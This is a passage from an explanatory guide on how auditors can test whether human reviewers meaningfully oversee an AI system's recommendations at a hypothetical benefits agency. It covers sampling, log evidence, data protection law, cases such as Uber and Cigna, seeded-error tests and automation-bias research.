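If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4.9 × 0.2, or about 2. The 59 claims then give about as much information as 30 independent ones, and if all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5% instead of 5%. If ρ were 1, they would give as much information as ten claims, and the bound would be 26%. The auditor rarely knows ρ in advance, which is a good reason to spread the sample over as many reviewers as possible. At the invented agency with only ten reviewers, a random draw from all 96,000 claims avoids the problem, at least for conclusions about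 that year's claims.

Failures can also cluster in time. If the agency skipped reviews for two weeks, a random sample of 59 would have a 10% chance of missing every affected claim. A systematic sample would do better, because the auditor sorts the claims by date, starts at a random point and takes every 1,627th claim, so at least two of the sampled claims must fall within those two weeks. Systematic sampling works badly if the interval matches a regular pattern in the records.

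### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

Auditors can generalise from a sample to the whole population only if they selected the records at random and every record could have been chosen. Auditors sometimes select haphazardly instead, using neither random numbers nor a deliberate pattern, which can introduce bias. The FRC found teams that had entered "random" in their sample calculator but selected records haphazardly. Auditing standards allow haphazard selection, but the calculations above require random selection, and any spreadsheet can generate the random numbers. The audited organisation should have no say in which records are selected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines, forbids the audited organisation from influencing the selection and requires auditors to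 justify their sample size and method in the report.

A simple random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. Refusals are 15% of the agency's decisions, so 59 random claims would include about nine of them. If all nine passed, the failure rate among refusals could still be as high as 28%. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the population into groups and draws at random from each. If 59 refusals and 59 approvals were drawn and all passed, the result would support a 5% limit on the failure rate in each group.

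The auditor then has to weight the results to describe the whole population. Suppose six refusals and one approval in the sample fail. The sample's failure rate is 7 out of 118, or 5.9%, but refusals make up half of the sample and only 15% of all claims. The weighted estimate is 0.15 × 10.2% + 0.85 × 1.7%, or about 3%.

Auditors can also sensibly group records by reviewer, office or system version, and GAO requires separate samples where the auditor concludes that different locations are separate populations. But each added grouping multiplies the number of records needed. Ten reviewers, two outcomes and five system versions make 100 groups, so sampling 59 records from each would take 5,900 records. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right*, warn that groups can become too many or too small to interpret. They also compared online platforms' published risk assessments,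 and found that Snapchat gave a margin of error while YouTube cited "statistically significant samples" without stating their size, which readers need to judge a sample.

In a risk-targeted sample, the auditor picks suspicious records, such as claims that a reviewer confirmed within five seconds. This is often the quickest way to find failures, but GAO warns that the results apply only to the records selected. If 30 of 60 suspicious claims fail, the auditor has found 30 failures but can't infer that 50% of all claims fail. If none fail, there may still be failures among the claims that weren't selected. FRC similarly warns in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) that readers should not extrapolate its findings to all of a firm's audits, because it uses risk to choose which audits to inspect.

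Auditors can combine the two approaches by inspecting every suspicious claim and drawing a random sample from the rest. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents another option, which uses an AI system's risk scores to make some records more likely to be drawn. The draw is still random, and the auditor knows each record's probability of selection, so the calculation can give less weight to records that were more likely to be drawn. The method remains valid even if the scores are poor, though the auditor may have to inspect more records. It also lets the auditor recalculate after each record and stop once the estimate is precise enough, without the second-chance problem of an extended sample.

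### Decisions that the auditor should read in full

Sampling is a poor choice when decisions are few and a single failure could do great harm. Suppose the agency made 40 decisions in the year to recover very large sums from claimants, and staff skipped the review in one case. A random sample of 20 would miss that case half the time. The auditor should read all 40, along with every approval of a new system version, since those are also few.

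In financial auditing, GAO considers testing every item most appropriate for populations made up of a few large items. PCAOB tells auditors testing account balances to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk. In a governance audit, the decision to accept that risk should depend on the harm to the people affected as well as the money involved.

### Checking every record with software

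Software can run simple tests on all 96,000 claims to find those with no named reviewer, those with a review dated after the decision letter, and those that a reviewer confirmed without opening a document. These tests have no sampling error and could find a two-week lapse in minutes. The FRC reported that some firms were moving from sampling towards data analysis, most often for revenue. One firm expected sampling to become a last resort for gathering evidence about transactions and balances, while others said their clients' data were often not good enough for data analysis. Even the firms most enthusiastic about data analysis expected to keep using samples to test controls.

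Software finds only failures that leave a trace in the data. It can show that a reviewer opened a payslip, but not that the reviewer understood it. More generally, the PCAOB says that auditors can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious error, because the procedure was unsuitable or they didn't recognise the error when they saw it.

An AI system could read the reviewers' notes on every claim and flag reviews that look inadequate, but it would make mistakes. Shekhar and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how accurate such a system will be on a new company's records, so its output alone can't support a statistical conclusion. The auditor can estimate how often it errs by checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims. Suppose the system flags 1,200 claims, and the auditor reads a random sample of 299 from the other 94,800 and finds no inadequate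 reviews. At 95% confidence, the system could still have missed up to about 950.

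## Testing what information reviewers had when they decided

When the benefits agency says that a person reviews every decision, claimants will assume that the reviewer has the relevant information and uses it. An auditor has to ask whether the documents were available before the decision, whether the reviewer opened them, and whether the reviewer took them into account. Computer records can usually show whether a document was available and often whether somebody opened it. The auditor can only infer whether the reviewer considered it, using notes, the outcome and what the reviewer can explain afterwards.

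### What counts as meaningful involvement

Data protection law supplies some of the audit criteria. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". So if the agency's reviewers confirm recommendations without reading them, its decisions are still solely automated. They may still be lawful, because Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are authorised by law, necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. But the agency would have to show that an exception applied, and its public statement would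 be misleading.

The Court of Justice of the EU widened the restriction in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. An auditor should therefore check what other information the reviewer had, because a reviewer who sees only a recommendation can hardly draw on anything else. The SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying the ruling to a recommendation that an agency generates for its own staff requires further argument.

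Two Dutch cases against Uber depended on whether people had really taken part in blocking drivers' accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations. The best evidence of whether it had would be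 records made at the time showing who looked at each driver's file and what the file contained.

UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" (Article 22A of the UK GDPR). The new rules permit most such decisions, subject to safeguards. They took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they are not retroactive. An auditor examining a British agency's decisions for 2026 would have to judge those from January under the old Article 22.

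ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, divides meaningful human involvement into parts that are easier to check. The reviewer should assess the decision while there is still time to change it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system through suitable training, and take the relevant data into account. These conditions apply to every decision, so occasional spot-checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. The guidance is not final. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

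The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, though it doesn't offer this as a legal interpretation. A reviewer who reads every file with care but never spots an error could satisfy the ICO's draft criteria but fail to meet the TechDispatch's definition. The auditor needs to decide which standard the agency's claim implies, because a single case can show whether the reviewer read the file but not whether review improves decisions.

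### What each kind of record can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Archived screen | What the software displayed beside the recommendation | Whether the reviewer looked at it or scrolled down |
| Document-access log | Which account opened which document, and when | Whether anyone read it, or reached it by another route |
| System version | Which model and screen layout the agency was using | What this reviewer saw, if the display varied between claims |
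| Time open | The longest the reviewer could have spent on the document in that session | Whether the reviewer was reading or at lunch |
| Reviewer's notes | Which facts and reasons somebody recorded | Whether they came from the file, a template or an AI draft |
| Committee papers | What the members received before a meeting | Whether they read it |
| Minutes | What the secretary recorded of the discussion | What the secretary left out or changed later |

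Reviewers' notes vary most in their value as evidence. "Evidence considered, refusal confirmed" fits any refusal, and the auditor can search the log to see how many claims have exactly the same note. If the payslip is the only document that shows overtime in February, a note mentioning that overtime is much better evidence that the reviewer opened the payslip. The auditor can't infer this if the AI's summary also mentioned the overtime, or if the software drafts notes for reviewers to accept.

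An archived screen matters more when a language model writes part of what the reviewer sees. The agency has to keep the text it displayed, because running the model again may not reproduce it. If the agency kept only the claim and the recommendation, nobody can find out what the reviewer saw about the payslips.

Meeting papers and minutes are the main evidence for decisions about the system itself, such as a committee's approval of a new version. The auditor compares the date of the test results and the time the secretary sent out the papers with the time of the meeting. If members received 140 pages an hour before the meeting, few of them could have read the papers. If the results are dated the day after the meeting, the committee approved the version without them, even if the minutes record otherwise. The same comparison applies to committees that decide whether to release frontier models.

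### Whether a record can answer the question at all

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a general test for whether a record can support a yes-or-no finding, such as whether a person was able to intervene. The paper, published in July, concerns AI agents, which choose their own steps as they work, but the argument applies equally to the agency's log. Janssen calls a record E adequate for a question D if some procedure f can work out the true answer from the record alone, for every case in scope:

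f(E) = the true answer to D

If two different situations leave the same record, auditors cannot tell from it which one occurred. Suppose reviewer 7 could have changed a refusal, while reviewer 8's "change" button was disabled. Both clicked "confirm" and left the entry "confirmed, 14:02". No analysis of that entry can establish which of them was able to intervene, even if a hash chain protects the log.

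Janssen then argues that an adequate record must link events to the relevant legal category, which Janssen calls typing, and contain the relation on which the answer depends. An entry that account 7 opened document 4417 is of little use until the auditor knows that the document is a payslip, and so evidence of income (the typing), and that account 7 opened it before confirming the refusal (the relation). To show whether a person could intervene, the record needs to include the reviewer's authority at that moment and the time left before the decision took effect. Sharma and Shah (2026) similarly argue in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a trace may include every call an AI agent makes and still not show whose delegated authority it acted under.

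The argument about identical records is sound, but close to a matter of logic. The claim about typing and relations is harder to assess. Janssen supports it with four examples, each of which compares a question with a "bare log" that is assumed to lack these features. The criterion also accepts any "functionally equivalent form" of them, so if a plain log did answer one of the questions, a defender could reply that it must have contained the features in some form. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may prove trivial and proposes an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare log, one using a log with relations added, and one using a log with both relations and typing. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. Nobody had run the experiment when the paper appeared.

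Janssen's definition of an answer is also stricter than auditors need. Suppose observation suggests that a payslip stays open for more than a minute 90% of the time when reviewers read it and 5% of the time when they don't. An auditor who thought it equally likely that a reviewer had or hadn't read a payslip, and then found that it was open for two minutes, should raise the probability of reading to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. The time doesn't settle the question, so it isn't an answer by Janssen's definition, but it is useful evidence. Auditors also combine records, so a bare log may become adequate once they add the table of staff permissions.

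The criterion is most useful before the audit period starts. The agency can list the questions an auditor will ask and check that a good review and an empty one would leave different records. Janssen claims only that typing and relations are necessary. A record with both can still be false, and the criterion excludes evaluative questions, probably including whether a review was meaningful.

### Why a signature is weak evidence

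Financial auditors have an established method for a similar problem. In a management review control, a manager compares figures that other people or systems have produced with what they expected and investigates any large differences. PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (Staff Audit Practice Alert 11, 2013) explains how to test such a control under US auditing standards. According to the alert, checking that somebody signed off the review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control was effective. A signature doesn't show how much work the manager did before signing.

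The alert followed inspections in which the regulator's staff found that audit firms lacked enough evidence for their opinion on internal control in 46 of 309 audits. Inadequate testing of management reviews was among the most frequent faults in audits of this kind.

To test the design of such a control, the auditor checks whether the review is precise enough to catch the errors that matter. At the benefits agency, a team leader who looks at the monthly refusal rate might notice if it doubled, but not that one family was wrongly refused. The auditor also checks the threshold for investigating. If reviewers open payslips only when the AI's income figure differs from the application form by more than €200, they will miss smaller errors and any error that appears in both places.

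To test whether reviews work in practice, the auditor repeats some of them. In the PCAOB's worked example, managers at four branches compare each month's expenses with the previous year's and with forecasts, then discuss large differences with the chief financial officer. The auditor obtains the information a branch manager used, repeats the analysis and checks whether it shows the same differences. The auditor also observes some of the meetings or reads summaries of them, and inspects what the chief financial officer received. A manager who signed every month but missed a difference the auditor found would fail this test.

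The auditor also has to test the reports that the managers relied on. The regulator's staff criticised firms that tested a review but not the query that had extracted its data. The benefits agency has the same weakness if its reviewers rely on an income figure that software reads from the payslips. If the software picks up gross pay where the rules require net pay, even a conscientious reviewer who applies the correct income limit could confirm a wrong refusal. The auditor should check a sample of these figures against the payslips and find out how the software chooses which documents to show reviewers.

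If a vendor runs the screen, it may offer its own assurance report. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence*, which summarises a later PCAOB publication, says auditors need to do further work if such a report doesn't cover the accuracy and completeness of the information.

The PCAOB also warns auditors not to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. The benefits agency's outcomes might be correct because the AI was right, even if the reviewers contributed nothing. The financial method is too lenient for benefit claims in one respect, because auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and wrongly refusing one family's claim would never meet that threshold.

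### Reconstructing one refusal

The most thorough test is to reconstruct individual decisions. Suppose the AI recommended refusing a claim because the claimant's monthly income was €1,520, above the €1,400 limit. Reviewer 7 confirmed the refusal on 12 March at 14:02 and ticked a box stating that they had considered all the documents on file.

**Restoring the file.** The auditor first rebuilds the file as it stood at 14:02, removing two letters that were added later. One is an appeal letter from April. In the other, the employer explains that February's pay included €180 of back pay, which the agency's rules exclude from income. That letter is dated 10 March and reached the mailroom on 11 March, but nobody scanned it until 13 March. The agency had it when it refused the claim, but the reviewer did not, so an auditor who relied on the letter's date would wrongly blame the reviewer for overlooking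 it. The February payslip was in the file, and its second page lists the back pay. The auditor also restores the screen layout in use that day and the text the AI displayed.

The auditor then compares the access log with the reviewer's attestation. The log shows reviewer 7's account opening the claim at 14:01:20, opening the application form five seconds later and confirming the refusal at 14:02:05. It has no entry for the payslip, but that is evidence only if opening the payslip would have created one. Before concluding that the ticked box was false, the auditor therefore opens a payslip from a test account to see whether the log records it. The auditor also checks whether the main screen displays a preview, since the reviewer could have seen the payslip there without opening it.

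**Deciding the claim again.** An independent expert in benefits law receives the restored file without the AI's recommendation, the outcome or the appeal. The expert finds the back pay, calculates an income of €1,340 and approves the claim. The expert then reads the recommendation, which the reviewer had seen, and records whether it would have changed their decision. Where the rules leave room for judgement, a second expert should also decide the claim, because one expert might reasonably disagree with the reviewer. If an expert can't decide without a document that wasn't in the file, the review's design is at fault.

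If the expert had also refused the claim, the auditor would have learned little about the review. The agency's system is right in 95% of cases, so a reviewer who confirmed every decision without reading the case would match a perfect expert 95% of the time. A diligent reviewer who caught four in five of the system's errors and added none would match the expert 99% of the time. Agreement on a single case therefore barely distinguishes the two reviewers. Reconstruction is most informative where the AI was wrong, and the auditor can look for such cases among successful appeals, as long as the auditor doesn't treat them as a random sample.

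**Interviewing the reviewer.** The interview comes last so that the auditor can ask specific questions and check the answers. Reviewer 7 will have handled about 4,800 more claims by September and probably won't remember this one, so the auditor should give them the restored file and ask them to work through it aloud. If they go straight to the payslips, the auditor should ask why the log doesn't show them doing so in March. The reviewer may have a good explanation, such as having had the payslips open in an older system on a second monitor, which the auditor can verify from that system's log. They may also say that a manager told the team to skip payslips that week, which would change what the audit needs to investigate.

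Unless the interview changes the findings, the auditor can report that reviewer 7 confirmed the refusal without opening the payslip that contradicted it, and that a scanning delay kept a relevant letter out of the file. The unopened payslip is a failure of operating effectiveness, while the delay is a failure of design that could affect every reviewer.

Reconstruction takes hours per case and depends on the agency having kept old screens, scan times and access records. If those records are missing, the auditor can still ask an expert to decide the claim again from the surviving documents, though this tests only the outcome and not what the reviewer knew.

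### Time per case

Reviewer 7 spent 45 seconds on the claim, which is enough time to read 180 words at 240 words a minute. A claim file might contain 1,800. Review times can therefore show that a reviewer didn't read the whole file, but they can't prove that a reviewer did, because reviewers who learn that an auditor is timing them can leave files open while they do something else.

Reading speed alone is a crude standard because an experienced reviewer may not need to read every page. The auditor can set a better one by timing competent reviewers while they properly examine a range of claims, and can then look at decisions that took much less time. Simple claims need a lower threshold than complicated ones.

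Average review times can hide rushed decisions. Suppose a reviewer decides 38 claims in a day, spending ten seconds each on 28 of them and 22 minutes each on the other ten. The average is just under six minutes, which may look respectable, but nearly three-quarters of the claims got only ten seconds. The auditor therefore needs the whole distribution of review times, ideally split by outcome. Overlapping sessions also inflate recorded time. A reviewer who opens 20 claims in separate tabs and closes them all an hour later has 20 hours of recorded time, but can have spent an average of no more than three minutes on each claim.

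ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A class action filed in July 2023 alleges that Cigna used its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software to reject claims automatically. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the plaintiffs say that California law required Cigna to examine each claim individually.

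Cigna has replied that PxDx is not AI but a simple tool that helps doctors get paid faster. It says the software checks, after patients have had the treatment, whether the codes for common, low-cost procedures match its coverage policies. In court, Cigna submitted an affidavit to show that PxDx had not denied the claims of three of the plaintiffs, and the judge accepted that those three lacked standing. The order of 30 March 2025 also dismissed the claims for improperly denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but allowed the case to proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported.

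If the 1.2-second figure is right, Cigna's doctors can't have opened most of the files. The figure may come from doctors approving claims in batches, with the time for each batch divided by the number of claims in it, but that wouldn't show that they opened the files. Whether they had to is still in dispute. Reading a patient's file might change nothing if a coverage rule fully determines the answer, but a doctor who never opens the file can't find any grounds for an exception that it may contain. An auditor could establish the review times from computer records, but would need the legal criteria to say whether they amounted to a breach.

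The court has not yet decided that. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked the court to set deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's opposition. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the parties have agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both cases.

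## Testing whether reviewers have the competence, authority and time

A reviewer can open every document in a claim file and still confirm a wrong refusal. They may not know the benefit rules well enough, they may have forty more claims to finish that day, or they may have learned that managers dislike disagreement. The auditor needs different evidence to test for each problem.

### Legal requirements and audit guidance

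According to the European Commission, Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 mainly concerns how providers design the system. According to the Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable reviewers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

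Neither article sets a minimum for training hours or for the share of errors reviewers must catch. A reviewer could be fully aware of automation bias and still miss most errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the benefits agency, the context would include the caseload and the managers' targets, which the system's supplier doesn't control.

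ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, expects organisations to give reviewers appropriate qualifications, adequate training and a manageable caseload. Reviewers should also be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their reporting lines should appear in job descriptions and the wider organisational structure. The toolkit suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful, but only as an option. An organisation could therefore meet all of ICO's main expectations without measuring whether its reviewers catch errors.

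### Credentials, knowledge tests and measured performance

Credentials, such as a law degree or a training certificate, are the easiest evidence of competence to collect. They are also the weakest, because they don't show whether a reviewer catches errors or confirms every decision.

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial can't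 show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, but it did not make them immune to the AI's errors.

Years of experience are also an imperfect guide to competence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated 80%, 81% and 82% of the images correctly when the suggestions were right, but 20%, 25% and 46% when they were wrong. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those images wrong. An auditor who tested these radiologists only on correct suggestions would have seen almost no difference between the groups.

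Knowledge tests are better evidence of competence than credentials. If a reviewer doesn't know that the agency excludes back pay from income, they are unlikely to notice when the AI includes it. But Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that knowing an AI makes things up is different from catching it in one's own work under time pressure. They also cite a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which measured performance. Most instruments in the field ask people to rate themselves.

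The best evidence is how reviewers perform on cases, though ordinary cases are an inefficient test, because a reviewer who accepts everything the agency's AI recommends will still be right 95% of the time. Peh and colleagues call this success rate the "AI floor" and derive how much it weakens a test. If c is the floor and P is the success rate of the person taking the test, the information that the tester gains about that person shrinks by a factor of:

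1 − c/P

For a diligent reviewer who is right 99% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 0.04. On a case where the AI is known to be wrong, the floor is zero, so no information is lost. The auditor would therefore need about 25 ordinary claims to learn as much about this reviewer as from one seeded error.

### Running a seeded-error test

Suppose the auditor plans to seed 200 wrong recommendations among the benefits agency's real ones, 20 for each of the ten reviewers.

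The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of mistyped figures, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying the definitions in their instructions. An agency that planted mostly typing errors could report a high catch rate. The auditor should instead copy errors that the system has made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. Successful appeals reveal some of these errors, but claimants rarely appeal when the agency wrongly approves a claim, so the auditor should also have an expert decide a random sample of claims again.

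Before planting errors to test reviewers, auditors should check that reviewers could find them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked 12 people with teaching experience to check the ratings. It altered 34 ratings but discarded eight because experts disagreed about the right answer or nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. At the agency, two benefits experts should each find the error using only the file and screen that the reviewer will have.

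Each reviewer handles about 44 claims a day, and the AI is wrong on about two of them. Adding one seeded error a week to the queue would hardly change that rate, and the test would take about five months. In the trial with doctors, those who received flawed advice met errors in half of their cases, and reviewers who met errors that often might become unusually suspicious. The agency should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when. The seeded claims also need to look ordinary, since reviewers will soon notice if none of the claimants appear in the agency's other systems.

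**Protecting claimants.** The safest seeded claim is a copy of a closed one with the personal details changed, because no real claimant depends on the result. The software should block any letter or payment the copy would trigger. Altering the recommendation on a live claim is more realistic but much riskier, since a missed error could cost a family its rent money. If the auditor has to use live claims, an independent expert should decide each one first, and the agency should send out the expert's decision on time whatever the reviewer does. A manager outside the review team should hold the list of seeded claims and be able to stop the test. Afterwards, the auditor checks that every real claimant received the right decision and marks the seeded entries in the decision log so that nobody mistakes them for real claims whose letters went missing.

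The auditor decides beforehand what counts as catching a planted error. The reviewer should have to change the outcome or send the claim to a supervisor, because writing "income looks odd" and then confirming the refusal does not help the claimant. The reviewer's stated reason should also match the planted error. Peh and colleagues suggest letting a serious failure cap the overall score instead of deducting a few points. Similarly, an auditor could report small miscalculations separately from wrongful refusals that reviewers missed and that would have left someone without any income.

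If reviewer 7 catches ten of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 73%. A reviewer with a true rate of 27% would catch ten or more only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 73% would catch ten or fewer equally rarely. If the whole team catches 100 of 200, the interval narrows to about 43% to 57%. If the seeded errors were as hard to spot as real ones, the reviewers would miss roughly 2,100 to 2,700 of the approximately 4,800 wrong recommendations the AI makes each year.

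Twenty errors are too few to rank or discipline individual reviewers. If all ten reviewers had a true catch rate of 50%, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one caught six or fewer. The agency should agree before the test that managers will receive only the team's result, or reviewers will have good reason to resist the test.

Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener responds. It then usually displays a message that the image was fake, so the passenger faces little or no delay. Benefit claims are harder to test this way because finding an error may require comparing two documents and applying a rule, so an expert has to prepare each test claim.

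### Hits, false alarms and d′

A catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who changes every recommendation catches every error. The auditor also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer changes. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, participants caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. If H is the hit rate (the share of errors caught), F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then:

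d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A reviewer who can't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones has a d′ of 0, and higher values mean better discrimination. The results from Dong and colleagues give a d′ of about 1.1. The formula assumes that the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong recommendations both follow normal curves with the same spread. It doesn't work if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts commonly add half a case to each count.

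Two reviewers can have the same d′ but different thresholds for objecting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate this threshold from the ability to discriminate, because people with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. The difference matters greatly at the agency, where each reviewer receives about 480 wrong recommendations and 9,120 correct ones a year:

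| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about changing | 50% | 1% | 2.3 | 240 | 91 | 331 |
| Quick to change | 80% | 7% | 2.3 | 384 | 638 | 734 |
| Changes half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 240 | 4,560 | 4,800 |

The second reviewer catches more errors than the first but leaves claimants worse off than the AI would alone, since it would make only 480 errors. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so review reduces the total number of errors only if:

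F < H/19

For a team with a 50% hit rate, the false-alarm limit is 2.6%. Suppose the auditor also examines 1,000 claims with correct recommendations and finds that reviewers wrongly changed 20 of them. The false-alarm rate is 2%, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the auditor can't be confident that the review does more good than harm. Some errors are also more harmful than others. Wrongly refusing a family may be far worse than wrongly approving one, while a false alarm that only leads to a second check takes a few minutes. The auditor should therefore report hits and false alarms separately for refusals and approvals.

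*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between detecting errors and "synergy". Synergy requires people to correct the AI when it is wrong and rely on it when it is right, well enough that they and the AI together do better than either would alone. The agency's claim that a person reviews every decision doesn't promise synergy, though many claimants would probably assume it.

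### What helps people catch errors

Researchers disagree about how strong automation bias is among professionals doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Three others used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

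The later trial makes that explanation less convincing because its participants were doctors diagnosing patients, though the patients were fictional. The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, incorrect AI feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, far less than in the mammography experiment. Participants in the radiography study made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them, although the two studies differ in other ways. An auditor can't predict from these results how the agency's ten reviewers will perform, which is a strong reason to test them on their own work.

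The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch on human oversight recommends showing reviewers examples of system failures, and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. Warnings about particular cases can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong ChatGPT advice. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. A traffic light could also mislead reviewers if the other models shared the first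 one's error.

Explanations of a system's recommendations may help or hinder reviewers in catching errors, so providing them doesn't show that an agency's reviewers can do so. TechDispatch describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with an AI's help. Their accuracy fell when wrong recommendations came with limited but easily readable explanations. TechDispatch also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. The effect may depend largely on whether the explanation makes the recommendation easier to check. For example, "Income above limit" repeats the conclusion, whereas "February pay of €1,520, payslip page 1" directs the reviewer to the document. The auditor can compare these two kinds of explanation by testing reviewers on the same seeded errors with each.

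Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and found no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. The experiment didn't test whether people catch more errors when they have to justify their decisions to someone.

To test the effect of extra work, the study required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Many organisations require written reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, which might have a similar effect. Requiring a short reason for confirmations as well would remove that imbalance, though it would take time reviewers may not have.

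Participants' attitudes mattered more than the bonus. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct figures. An agency that recruits reviewers for their enthusiasm about its new system might therefore be choosing less accurate ones.

### Whether the caseload leaves enough time

The auditor can check the caseload with simple arithmetic. If each of the ten reviewers works 220 seven-hour days a year, the team has:

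10 × 220 × 7 × 60 = 924,000 minutes

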